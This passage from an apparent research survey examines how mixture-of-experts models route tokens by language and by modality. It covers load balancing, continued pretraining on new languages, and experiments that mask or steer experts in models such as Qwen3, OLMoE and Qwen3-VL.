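Forcing text into these experts with the learned bias raised the prediction loss on text by about 0.06, which suggests that text was going to experts that suited it less well. The bias also raised these experts' share of the selections for image tokens from 27% to 59%. This happened because the bias is the same for every token, so a bias large enough to bring in text brings in even more images. Accuracy on four image tests changed by at most three questions out of 40.

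### How balancing can have opposite effects

Load balancing constrains only the total number of tokens each expert receives from the pool. It can suppress or enlarge a division between languages or modalities, depending on what the pool contains. In the following examples, the router sends each token to one of four experts, the balancing loss is the one introduced earlier, and the router weights match the token shares.

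| Tokens in the pool | How the router divides them | Balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| French only | French on two experts | 2.00 |
| French only | French on all four | 1.00 |
| Half French, half Japanese | Two experts each | 1.00 |
| Three quarters image, one quarter text | Two experts each | 1.25 |
| Three quarters image, one quarter text | Images on three, text on one | 1.00 |

When the load-balancing loss is computed over only French tokens, it is lowest if they are spread evenly across all the experts, so balancing works against language specialization. When the tokens are half French and half Japanese, the experts can be completely divided between the two languages without raising the loss. When images outnumber text, the router can lower the loss by giving images an additional expert, even if two would have been enough. The router could also balance the load by mixing images and text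 on every expert, so balancing alone doesn't produce a division. Dividing them is the easier solution because the hidden states of images and text are far apart.

Balancing can separate or mix both languages and modalities. English takes up about half of the decoder experts in a translation model for the same reason that images take up three experts in the table. When Qwen3-VL is trained only on text, as with the French-only pool, balancing pushes text into experts that had been used almost exclusively for images. Mustafa and colleagues' extra losses for LIMoE control the spread of text separately, whatever else is in the batch.

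In practice, though, small pools should make it harder to separate languages than modalities. A training sequence is usually in one language, so a pool of two or three sequences may contain only one or two languages. A sequence with a picture and a question about it contains both modalities, so the router can separate them even when the pool is a single such sequence. This may be one reason experts divide more consistently by modality than by language, but Qiu and colleagues did not test models that process images.

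Gemma-4 also uses far fewer tokens per image than Kimi-VL or Qwen3-VL, which could help explain why its images concentrate on relatively few experts. Unless its training data contained many more images, image tokens would have made up a smaller share of the total, and load balancing would have done less to spread them over experts that text does not use.

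## Does the language division persist through further training and larger scale?

The division in the last layers persists through further training, though it can weaken considerably when a model trained mostly on English is then trained on a more even mix of languages. Whether the division grows or shrinks with scale is still unknown. One recent study trained models of several sizes with the same recipe but did not report how the division changes with size alone.

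The studies of further training all start from models that were already trained, so they show how routing adapts to a new mix of languages, not how the division first forms.

### Teaching OLMoE more languages

OLMoE is a useful starting point because it was trained on about 5 trillion tokens of mostly English text. *Towards Democratizing LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes continued pretraining of OLMoE, meaning further next-token training, on new text in high- and low-resource languages with varied scripts and grammar. Afterwards, the early layers had general-purpose experts, and the later layers had strongly language-specific ones. Low-resource languages tended to reuse the experts of high-resource languages, especially where the two shared a script or were tokenized similarly.

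This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that Swahili and Bengali had more exclusive experts in Qwen3 than high-resource languages did. But neither language had a close relative among the ten languages studied. Both findings could hold if a low-resource language shares experts mainly when the model performs well in a similar language.

In a second study of OLMoE, *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 35 billion more tokens, less than 1% of what it had already seen. They sampled documents equally from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. To track routing, they averaged the router's softmax weights over 500 held-out documents per language, then computed the entropy of each language's average and the plain Jensen-Shannon divergence between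 languages.

Before balanced training, the final layer mostly separated English from the other languages, which all relied on a few experts and were routed similarly. The researchers expected balanced training to make routing more language-specific throughout the model, but divergence between languages rose mainly in the final layers. It stayed about the same in the middle layers and fell slightly in the first. The other languages also spread over more experts, though still not as widely as English.

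Divergence is lowest in the first layer, so the result does not match the U-shape that Bandarkar and colleagues found most clearly in Qwen3. They also found no clear U in OLMoE for most languages, so the difference may be specific to this model. The measure could also contribute, since plain divergence tends to be smaller where routing is spread more evenly.

Shared vocabulary was the best predictor of which languages had similar routing in the final layer. Across all pairs of 14 languages, the rank correlation between vocabulary overlap and routing divergence was −0.56. Other differences between languages had weaker correlations with divergence, at 0.46 for geography, 0.36 for sound systems, 0.30 for syntax and 0.11 for language family. Hindi and Marathi, which share over 90% of their tokens, had similar routing, while English and Dutch, which share about 9%, did not.

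However, vocabulary overlap partly measures shared script. A tokenizer built mainly for English probably breaks Hindi and Marathi into short fragments, and two languages written in Devanagari would share most of those fragments even if their words differed. The correlation therefore supports the idea that tokens influence late routing, but it doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of script.

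### Can the language experts help teach a related language?

Khandelwal and colleagues then used the routing to decide which experts to train for six new languages. They paired each with one of the seven languages the model had just learned: Catalan with Spanish, Estonian with Finnish, Marathi with Hindi, Slovak with Czech, Ukrainian with Russian, and Urdu with Arabic. Urdu and Arabic share a script and some vocabulary but belong to different language families.

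An expert counted as specific to Spanish, for example, if its share of Spanish tokens was more than one percentage point higher than its share of any other language's tokens. This is a lenient rule, since each expert in OLMoE would receive 12.5% of tokens if tokens were spread evenly. Typically, five to seven of the 64 experts in each of the last two layers met this rule. When the researchers raised the required lead to two points, no expert qualified for the Hindi–Marathi pair. So many of the preferences are slight, even where the division is strongest.

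The researchers trained the chosen experts, along with the routers in those two layers, on about 300 million tokens of the new language. They tested the models on MultiBLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. The table shows the average accuracy over the six new languages.

| What was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.9% |
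| Random experts | 73.8% |
| Experts specific to the related language | 78.7% |
| The 20 experts per layer that most favour the related language | 77.7% |
| Experts specific to the related language, plus five jointly used experts per layer | 83.6% |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

Training only the language-specific experts raised accuracy by just 1.8 points over the untrained model, while training random experts lowered it. Training the jointly used experts as well brought the gain to 6.7 points, about half the gain from training the whole model, while changing less than 2% of its parameters. The researchers didn't train the jointly used experts on their own, so it is unclear how much the language-specific ones contributed to this result.

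The strength of an expert's preference hardly mattered either. Reducing the required lead from one point to almost zero left the average practically unchanged, at 78.9%. On Belebele, the reading test, every method averaged between 29% and 33%, too close to the 25% expected from guessing to be very informative.

Longer training showed how much the languages still depended on jointly used experts. After 800 million tokens of Marathi, training only the language-specific and jointly used experts had lowered the model's scores from 96.0% to 71.1% in Russian and from 94.0% to 74.4% in Czech. Training the whole model barely affected either score. Selective training caused little forgetting in the other five languages.

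### Hebrew and Japanese

Larger models also moved towards sharing. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) compared Hebrew and English routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B before and after training on a mix of about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. They used parallel texts from TED talks and FLORES. Their score for each expert, the Language Specificity Index, is

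$$\mathrm{LSI}_i = \frac{a_i^{\mathrm{he}} - a_i^{\mathrm{en}}}{a_i^{\mathrm{he}} + a_i^{\mathrm{en}}}$$

where $a_i$ is the average router weight the expert receives in each language. At 0.1, the threshold for a preference, the expert's weight is only 22% higher in one language than in the other, so these experts are far from exclusive.

Japanese provides a second test on Qwen3, using a version called Swallow that other developers had trained further on Japanese text.

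| Model and training | Favour Hebrew or Japanese | Favour English | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Hebrew, before | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, Hebrew, after continued pretraining | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew, before | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew, after supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 123 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew, after continued pretraining | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Qwen3, Japanese, before | 25 | 36 | 67 |
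| Qwen3, Japanese, after continued pretraining | 23 | 20 | 85 |

By this measure, the share of experts with a language preference fell from 56.2% to 32.0% in Qwen3 and from 26.6% to 0.8% in Nemotron. Most of the drop in Qwen3 came from experts that had favoured English, while those favouring Hebrew or Japanese became only slightly less common.

The counts exaggerate how completely the division disappeared, because each score is an average over all layers and opposite preferences in different layers can cancel out. The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between Hebrew and English routing within each layer, which avoids this problem. In Nemotron, the average similarity rose from 0.818 to 0.957 after continued pretraining, leaving only small differences in most layers. But in every version of both models, similarity was lowest in the deepest layers.

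Hebrew had also been concentrated on relatively few experts in those layers. Continued pretraining spread it more widely, which largely removed the late drop in entropy in Nemotron and reduced it in Qwen3. For Japanese, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example prompts and answers, left Qwen3's last layers almost unchanged. But supervised fine-tuning on Hebrew corrected the late drop in Nemotron, so the type of training alone doesn't determine the outcome.

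Load balancing could explain why Hebrew spread across more experts, since a corpus that is 60% Hebrew leaves Hebrew more room than a mostly English one. But it doesn't explain why so many experts became language-neutral, because load balancing is equally compatible with each language having its own, fairer share of the experts.

If training balanced the load over only a few sequences at a time, that could explain the shift, as *ST-MoE* suggests for its encoder. Bar Joseph and colleagues found that routing adapted much less when they turned the balancing loss off, so balancing contributed to the change. They attribute the shift to experts specializing in functions that both languages need. This is also possible, but they didn't test what the neutral experts respond to.

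The test results also don't show that sharing experts made the models better at Hebrew. After continued pretraining, Nemotron's average over six Hebrew tests rose from 65.6 to 68.0. Almost all the gain came from one test, Israeli trivia, where its score rose from 58.1 to 72.1. New facts in the training text could explain that increase even if the routing contributed nothing.

Routing converges in the Hebrew study and diverges in OLMoE's last layers, but the two results mostly measure different things. The Hebrew study compares one language with English, and multilingual training also partly reduced the separation between English and other languages in OLMoE. The increase in OLMoE's average divergence includes differences among the other six languages, which the model had previously treated much alike. A model may need to learn several languages well before its late layers can distinguish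 them.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Group then Scale*, also found language specialization in a model's last five mixture-of-experts layers. When they added a loss that trained the router to classify languages, specialization often appeared in other layers too. However, their method allocates experts to groups of similar languages, so even the results without this loss are weaker evidence that the division emerges on its own.

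### One recipe at several sizes

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effects of model size and number of experts in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, which compares 64 decoder-only models. The models combined four sizes, from 93 to 590 million active parameters (those used for each token), with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts per layer and 1, 12, 50 or 200 training languages. All used the same tokenizer and the same weight on the balancing loss, and those with several experts sent each token to one of them. The larger models generally trained for longer, so the effects of size and training length are not fully separate.

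The researchers measured routing for the same 12 languages in the 36 combinations with at least 12 languages and at least four experts. In 29 of these, the average divergence between languages was lower in the middle third of the layers than in the outer two thirds. Routing therefore tends to be more similar across languages in the middle layers, even in models much smaller than Qwen3 and with as few as four experts per layer.

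They also measured how much the choice of expert reveals about a token's language, using mutual information. With equal weight on each of the 12 languages, this is

$$I = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{\ell} \sum_i p_i^{(\ell)} \log \frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\bar{p}_i}$$

where $p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the share of language $\ell$'s tokens that go to expert $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of that share over the languages. It is zero if all languages use the experts identically. With only two languages, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

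Training on more languages had no consistent effect on this measure. In models with 32 experts, going from 12 to 200 languages changed it by −0.016, +0.102, −0.043 and −0.044, from the smallest model to the largest. Chance differences between training runs may be just as large. The researchers trained models with 190 million active parameters from three random seeds and compared the effect of adding languages in 32-expert models to the effect in 16-expert models. The difference between the two effects was −0.035, +0.089 and −0.075 for the three seeds.

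Models of the same size were trained on the same total number of tokens, which also complicates the comparison. English made up 19.4% of the 12-language mix but only 5.7% of the 200-language mix. Any effect of adding languages is therefore combined with the effect of less training in each of the 12 languages tested.

The extra experts helped the models handle more languages. When Dag and colleagues matched training per language, expanding from 12 to 200 languages raised the prediction loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in models without separate experts, but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts. This benefit is not good evidence that the models gave each language its own experts, because the routing did not become consistently more language-specific. The additional parameters could help in other ways.

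The study reports how language-specific routing changes with the number of languages, but not how it changes with model size or the number of experts when the languages stay the same, so the main question about scale remains open. Any comparison of mutual information would also have to account for its upper limit, which with 12 languages is 2 bits for four experts and about 3.6 bits for 16 or 32. A rise with more experts could partly reflect that higher limit. Analyzing the trained models could answer the question about scale, at least up to 590 million active parameters.

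### What finished models can add

Finished models reach much larger sizes, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of scale. For example, Qwen3 and Nemotron are similar in size, but before further training on Hebrew, the share of experts with a language preference was twice as high in Qwen3 as in Nemotron. Both models have about 30 billion parameters, use slightly more than 3 billion per token, and have 128 experts per layer, not counting Nemotron's always-on expert.

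The number of layers is unlikely to explain the gap. Qwen3 has 48 mixture-of-experts layers to Nemotron's 23, and averaging over more layers should cancel out more of the preferences. The models also differ in their training data and architecture. Qwen3 was trained on 119 languages and Nemotron on 20, with little Hebrew. Nemotron also replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along a sequence differently. Any of these differences could affect the routing.

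A division by language doesn't require a particular model size. It appears in the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE, in models of about 30 billion parameters and in the 54.5-billion-parameter NLLB-200. Comparisons of finished models can't show that the division strengthens with size, and *ST-MoE* describes a large multilingual model with experts that handle several languages alike.

The evidence on modality has similar limits. Experts divide between images and text in models with 13.5 to 30 billion parameters, but those models also differ in their image encoders, data, balancing and training tasks. The modality division seems harder to undo with further training than the language division. In Qwen3-VL, text-only training moved little text into the vision-exclusive experts unless a learned bias forced it there. But that training lasted only 1,200 steps, so it isn't a fair comparison with the 35 billion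 tokens that changed OLMoE's routing.

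## What is lost when language or vision experts are removed?

Removing a language's experts can sharply reduce a model's accuracy in that language, whereas removing vision experts has little effect. When Chen and colleagues masked the Swahili experts in the first five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, its accuracy on Swahili mathematics problems fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. When Ge and colleagues removed all 727 vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL, its accuracy on questions about images hardly changed. So although experts divide more consistently by modality than by language, the evidence that models depend on the division is stronger for language.

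### Three ways to remove an expert

Researchers can remove an expert by re-routing its tokens to the next-best experts or by zeroing its output. In the earlier four-expert layer, scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 give the first two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Re-routing around the first expert sends the token to the second and third, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If researchers zero the first expert's output instead, the layer adds only 0.27 times the second expert's output.

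Both methods normally remove an expert for every token. In a vision-language model, the same expert may process both image patches and the words of the question and answer, so removing it for every token combines the effects of losing both roles. Ge and colleagues therefore also remove experts only at image positions or only at text positions. An expert removed only at image positions is still available for every word, so any loss must come from its work on the image.

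### Masking one language's experts

Chen and colleagues used re-routing. For each of eight languages, they masked that language's exclusive experts in five of Qwen3's 48 layers at a time, either the first five, five in the middle (23 to 27) or the last five. They considered only the 15 experts that a language uses most in each layer, so a mask can remove at most 75 of the 640 experts in its five layers.

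The table shows the model's percentage of correct answers on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated into many languages.

| Language | Intact model | Own early experts masked | Another language's early experts masked (average) | Own middle experts masked | Own late experts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
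| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

Masking early experts hurts performance most in Swahili and Bengali, the two low-resource languages. Chinese loses 5.6 points, and English and French barely change. The model's written solutions repeatedly get the problems' conditions wrong, which suggests that it can no longer interpret the problems correctly. It still writes in the right language, though. With its early Swahili experts masked, 95.6% of its answers to Swahili problems were in Swahili, up from 90.8% before masking.

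The effect was smaller on XQuAD, a reading test in a partly different set of languages. Masking early experts lowered the average score across five languages from 61.4 to 58.3. Greek lost 9.0 points and English 5.0, while Arabic and Russian hardly changed. English may therefore depend on its early experts more than the mathematics results suggest.

In the middle layers, masking lowered performance by 0.9 points on average. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that these layers work independently of language. The result fits that view, but the drop could also be small because languages have the fewest exclusive experts in these layers, so fewer were masked. A stronger test would mask equal numbers of experts at each depth.

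Bandarkar and colleagues suppressed experts that favour languages other than English. Suppressing many of them in the middle layers caused no major loss in performance, but doing so in the early and late layers caused a large drop. Experts for mathematics or medicine showed the reverse pattern. The researchers ran these tests while looking for ways to improve the models, and they give no figures for them.

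### Right answers in the wrong language

Masking late experts instead leaves accuracy on the mathematics problems in French about the same, but reduces the share of answers written in French from 88.0% to 3.6%. The answer to each problem is a number, so a correct solution in the wrong language still counts as correct.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they gave the model sentences from FLORES and told it which language to write in. It sometimes switched languages even when it only had to repeat a text in its original language. The table shows the percentage of outputs in the intended language.

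| Language | Mathematics, intact model | Mathematics, own late experts masked | FLORES, intact model | FLORES, own late experts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0 | 3.6 | 90.8 | 13.1 |
| German | 86.0 | 12.4 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Bengali | 97.6 | 24.8 | 99.6 | 46.4 |
| Japanese | 74.8 | 50.8 | 99.6 | 73.7 |
| Chinese | 95.2 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 65.7 |
| Swahili | 90.8 | 85.6 | 99.1 | 82.1 |
| Spanish | 95.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 85.6 |
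| English | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

When a language's experts are removed, the model tends to switch to a dominant or closely related language. English is unaffected, probably because the model falls back on it and many other experts can produce it.

The French result is surprising because high-resource languages have very few exclusive experts. A handful of experts in the last five layers seem to keep the model writing in French, although it can solve the problems without them. This supports the earlier explanation that experts in late layers specialize by language because those layers determine the next word.

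Swahili is an exception to this pattern. Masking its late experts leaves most answers in Swahili but lowers accuracy to 20.4%, so these experts seem to do more than choose the language. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's more detailed table gives 30.4% for the same test. That table also gives 76.4% instead of 72.4% for Bengali.

### Is the damage specific to the language?

As a control, Chen and colleagues also masked other languages' experts, but their summary of this control is mislabelled. For early layers, it lists Swahili accuracy as 87.1% when the model loses other languages' experts, far above the intact model's 54.8%. The detailed results show that 87.1% is the average accuracy in the seven other languages when the model loses its Swahili experts.

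The fourth column of the mathematics table above gives the correct comparison, calculated from the detailed results. Swahili loses 48.0 points when its own early experts are removed and an average of 7.5 when another language's are removed. For Bengali, the losses are 31.2 and 1.4 points. Most of the loss is therefore specific to the language whose experts are removed.

Bengali and Swahili also depend on each other's early experts, which the averages don't show. Masking Bengali's early experts lowers Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 34.4%, and masking Swahili's lowers Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%. The languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so some of their "exclusive" experts probably serve low-resource languages more generally. The rule allows this, since an expert can qualify with 41% of its summed routing frequencies from Bengali and 30% from Swahili. Swahili is also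 sensitive to masking in general. Its accuracy falls by at least 2.4 points whichever language's early experts are masked, and by 7.2 points when they are English or Chinese experts.

The late experts' effect on the language of the answer is also mostly specific to their own language. In one odd exception, masking German's late experts reduces the share of Chinese mathematics answers written in Chinese from 95.2% to 68.4%. On FLORES, masking the same experts affects only German.

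The study does not compare these masks with removing random experts, and the masks differ in size because some languages have more exclusive experts than others. Removing a random set of the same size would probably do much less damage than the Swahili mask. In Qwen3-VL, which has the same number of layers and experts as the model in the study, removing a random 12% of all experts lowers scores by only a few points, though on different tests.

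Heavy use is harder to rule out as an explanation. The masked experts are all among the 15 that the language uses most in their layer. Masking experts that Swahili uses just as heavily but shares with English might do as much damage, which would mean that Swahili depends on its most-used experts whether or not they are exclusive to it. The pruning of NLLB-200 leaves the same question open.

### Steering towards the experts used in English

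Researchers can also make the router choose certain experts more often instead of removing any. Bandarkar and colleagues did this to test whether routing other languages more like English improves performance, because the correlation they found between routing and reading accuracy could not establish that it does.

They took the mathematics and medicine experts they had identified from English text and raised their scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. In the milder version, the new score for expert $k$ is

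$$g_k' = g_k + \lambda \, s(g)$$

where $s(g)$ is the standard deviation of all the experts' scores for that token and $\lambda$ is 0.5. In the four-expert example, the standard deviation is about 1.08, so the boost is 0.54. If the third expert is the mathematics expert, its score rises from 0.5 to 1.04 and it narrowly displaces the second. In a stronger version, the expert's score is raised to the maximum for every token, which nearly always forces its selection.

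| Model | Mathematics experts promoted | Average accuracy before and after | Medicine experts promoted | Average accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% |

The averages cover only languages other than English. English lost 0.4 to 2.4 points in mathematics, so the promoted experts did not simply make the models better at the task. Results also varied among the other languages. In gpt-oss, Swahili gained 9.6 points in mathematics while Chinese lost 2.8, and in Qwen3, Thai lost 4.4.

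The improvement suggests that models lose some ability when questions in other languages are not routed to the experts that English questions would use. But routing seems to explain only a small part of the gap between English and other languages. Before steering, Qwen3 scored 95.2% on mathematics in English and 76.4% on average in the other languages, and steering closed about a twelfth of that gap. Differences in training text could account for much of the rest.

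Promoting experts even slightly outside the chosen middle layers made performance worse. The researchers tuned which experts to promote, and how strongly, for each model. If they tuned these on the test questions, the gains are somewhat inflated.

Chen and colleagues tried a related method on Qwen3. They promoted experts that English or Chinese uses but does not dominate, again in the middle layers, and tested the model in six other languages on the PolyMath mathematics collection. Steering towards English raised average accuracy from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering towards Chinese raised it to 81.5%. They report results for the best-performing steering strength, and this choice also tends to overstate the gain. Steering in the early or late layers lowered accuracy by about a point.

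The results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that steering works best between related languages. Swahili, which is unrelated to English, gained 7.2 points from steering towards English, almost two thirds of the total gain. German, which is closely related to English, gained nothing from the same steering. Steering towards Chinese raised Japanese by 0.8 points, but it raised German by the same amount. Scores move in steps of 0.8, so each of these gains is probably just one more question answered correctly.

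### Removing the vision-exclusive experts

Ge and colleagues tested three vision-language models on eight sets of 100 to 120 questions about images. Some questions ask whether an object is present, some ask about small details, and others require reading text in a photograph. For Qwen3-VL, they compared several groups of experts.

| Experts removed from Qwen3-VL | Positions | Average change over eight tests (points) |
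|---|---|---|
| All 727 vision-exclusive experts | all | −0.1 |
| 727 random experts | all | −1.1 |
| 344 heavily used vision-exclusive experts | all | −0.7 |
| 424 heavily used jointly used experts | all | −31.5 |
| The same 424 experts | image only | −1.0 |
| The same 424 experts | text only | −30.0 |

Removing random sets of experts does slightly more damage than removing the vision-exclusive set. Over the five main tests, repeated with five random draws, removing the random sets lowered scores by 2.4 points, while removing the vision-exclusive set lowered them by less than one. Zeroing the vision-exclusive experts instead of re-routing their tokens also makes little difference, so the model doesn't need substitutes for them.

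The results are similar in the other two models. Over the five main tests, removing the vision-exclusive experts changed accuracy by +1.8 points in Kimi-VL and −1.0 in Gemma-4, compared with +0.2 and −1.0 for removing random sets of experts. Gemma-4 lost 5.8 points on MMVP, a test built from pairs of images that image encoders tend to confuse, but none of its losses on other individual tests were clearly larger than chance.

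The experts' inputs and outputs don't explain why they are dispensable. The experts receive detailed patches more often than plain ones, and patches showing the object in question slightly more often than the background. Their outputs are also about as large, relative to their inputs, as those of other experts. Ge and colleagues conclude that the experts are redundant, meaning that the rest of the network doesn't need what they add.

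Heavy use by images does not by itself make an expert important for vision. The groups of 344 and 424 experts, which together are the 16 that images use most in each layer, receive similar shares of image selections (16.5% and 17.7%). Yet only removing the experts used jointly by images and text does much damage, almost entirely because of their work on text. Removing them also lowers scores by 22 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions without images.

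How often images use an expert is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Engmann and colleagues found the same for overall use in language models. In Qwen3-VL, how often text uses an expert is a better but imperfect guide. Removing 213 text-exclusive experts made the model less confident in recognizing objects from captions, but it still chose the right answer every time.

### Image positions and text positions

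Ge and colleagues went further and disabled every expert that the router can choose, first at all image positions and then at all text positions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

| Model | Text positions, five main tests | Image positions, five main tests | Image positions, reading text in images | Image positions, other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −45.0 | −3.0 | −11.7 | −0.8 |
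| Kimi-VL | −37.2 | −2.0 | −16.7 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-4 | −37.0 | −25.5 | −55.0 | −18.1 |

TextVQA tests whether a model can answer questions about text in photographs, such as the words on signs. It accounts for most of the drop in average score when experts are removed at image positions in Qwen3-VL, and all of the drop in Kimi-VL. On the other four tests, Qwen3-VL loses less than one point even though no expert processes any image token. Reading text in images is the only ability tested that clearly needs experts at image positions in all three models.

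A separate image encoder processes the picture before the language model receives it, and attention can carry the result to the words of the question and answer even when experts are removed. An image token can influence the answer only if attention in a later layer draws on it. Whatever the last layer's experts add to an image token therefore cannot affect the answer, and experts just before it can affect the answer only through the few layers that remain.

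Gemma-4 is different, and the reason is unclear. Its concentration of image tokens on relatively few experts doesn't explain the difference, because Kimi-VL without its balancing bias also concentrates them and loses only 3.8 points when experts are silenced at image positions. The always-on experts don't explain it either, since both models have an always-on component. Gemma-4 represents each image with at most 280 tokens, so each token may carry more information and need more processing, but nobody has tested this.

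Even in Gemma-4, removing the 123 vision-exclusive experts lowers performance by only 0.8 points. At image positions, the model relies partly on experts that text also uses, and removing 396 heavily used ones at those positions alone lowers performance by 6.2 points.

The tests are too small to rule out minor losses. Each has 120 questions, so one question is worth 0.8 points. If removing experts switches 10% of the answers between right and wrong, chance alone typically moves the score by about 3 points. Averaging over eight tests reduces this to about one point. The tests could therefore miss a real loss of one or two points, but not one as large as Swahili's. The study is also still a preprint.

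### Do images distract the router?

In a rival account, *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that routing at image positions does matter, because it can lead the model away from the experts it needs. The paper tries to explain why a vision-language model may solve a mathematics problem given as text but fail on a clear picture of the same text, even when it reads the picture correctly.

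Qwen3-VL solved 92.8% of 500 mathematics problems when they were given as text, and 87.4% to 89.0% when they were given as images in three styles. For the problems it solved only as text, around 70% of its failures on the image versions came from mistakes in reasoning, and the rest from mistakes in reading the image.

Images and text share meanings in the model's middle layers, as the semantic hub hypothesis predicts. This is evidence against one possible reason, that the model fails to connect what it sees to the concepts it uses for text. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the model a picture of a digit followed by typed arithmetic, such as a picture of 3 followed by "+ 2 =". They then altered the hidden states of the image tokens by subtracting the vector for the word form of that digit and adding the vector for another. In layers 8 to 42, this changed the answer to match the new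 digit more than 90% of the time.

They next examined routing and found that mathematics experts, identified much as Bandarkar and colleagues did, lie mostly in the middle layers. Experts that favour pictures of text over the same text typed out lie mostly in the first and last layers. Routing for the two versions of a problem also differs least in the middle layers, as it does for translations. The two versions match more closely in content than a photograph and a question about it, so this result suggests that differences in content contribute to the strong middle-layer division that Ge and colleagues measured.

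The image style with the lowest accuracy was also the one whose routing in the middle layers differed most from that of text. Xu and colleagues propose that images keep the router from activating the mathematics experts enough. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it rests on three styles whose accuracies differ by at most 8 problems out of 500.

A more direct test is to steer the model by promoting its mathematics experts, with the same kind of boost that Bandarkar and colleagues used for languages. The control promotes random experts instead. Across three models and six sets of problems, promoting the relevant experts consistently improved performance on complex visual reasoning, by up to 3.17%.

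The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, for three reasons.

- They define vision experts differently. An expert that receives 60% of image tokens and 30% of text tokens counts as a visual expert for Xu and colleagues, because the difference exceeds 20 percentage points, but it is far from vision-exclusive for Ge and colleagues. An expert that receives 10% of image tokens and 0.5% of text tokens is vision-exclusive but doesn't meet the other rule.
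- They test different abilities. Most of the questions that Ge and colleagues used need only a short answer about what is in a picture. A mathematics problem in an image requires long reasoning and also reading text from the image, the one ability that depended on image-position experts in every model.
- A boost can work at text positions. If the mathematics experts help mainly while the model writes out its solution, steering could improve reasoning even though the experts at image positions hardly matter.

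Researchers could find out which account is right by promoting the mathematics experts only at image positions, and then only at text positions. If the gain came from text positions, poor routing of the image tokens probably did not cause the mistakes.

### Why the language and vision results are hard to compare

The large effect of removing language experts and the small effect of removing vision experts come from quite different tests.

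| | Language experts | Vision experts |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Chen and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
| Models | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, Gemma-4 |
| When an expert counts as exclusive | more than 40% of its summed frequencies over ten languages, and among the language's 15 most used | image share more than ten times its text share, and above an even share |
| Layers affected | five at a time | all at once |
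| Main control | other languages' experts, in varying numbers | random sets of the same size in each layer |
| Main tasks | written solutions to mathematics problems, and translation | short answers about images |

The thresholds make the language experts less exclusive, so removing them is more likely to disrupt general processing. This can't explain the whole result, because masking Swahili's early experts leaves German, French and English accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. The difference in the number of layers should have the opposite effect, yet masking experts in five layers harms Swahili more than removing experts from all 48 layers harms vision.

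The tasks may matter more. A model writes a solution one token at a time, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Errors have less room to build up in a short answer, so damage that ruins a long solution might not show in a short one. The intact model also performs worse in Swahili than on most of the image tests.

Late language experts keep a model writing in the right language. Vision experts in these models have no equivalent role, because the models write in French or Bengali but never produce images. An equivalent test would require a model that generates images, such as Tong and colleagues'. For models that only read images, it is fairer to compare vision experts with early language experts, which help the model understand its input. Even then, Swahili and Bengali lose far more than vision does when their experts are removed, while French, Spanish and English lose about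 as little as vision.

Both tests could run on Qwen3-VL, since it handles many languages as well as images. Researchers could give it the same problems as typed Swahili and as pictures of that text, then remove equal numbers of Swahili, vision-exclusive and random experts from the same layers. With the same task, model and controls, only the kind of expert removed would differ.
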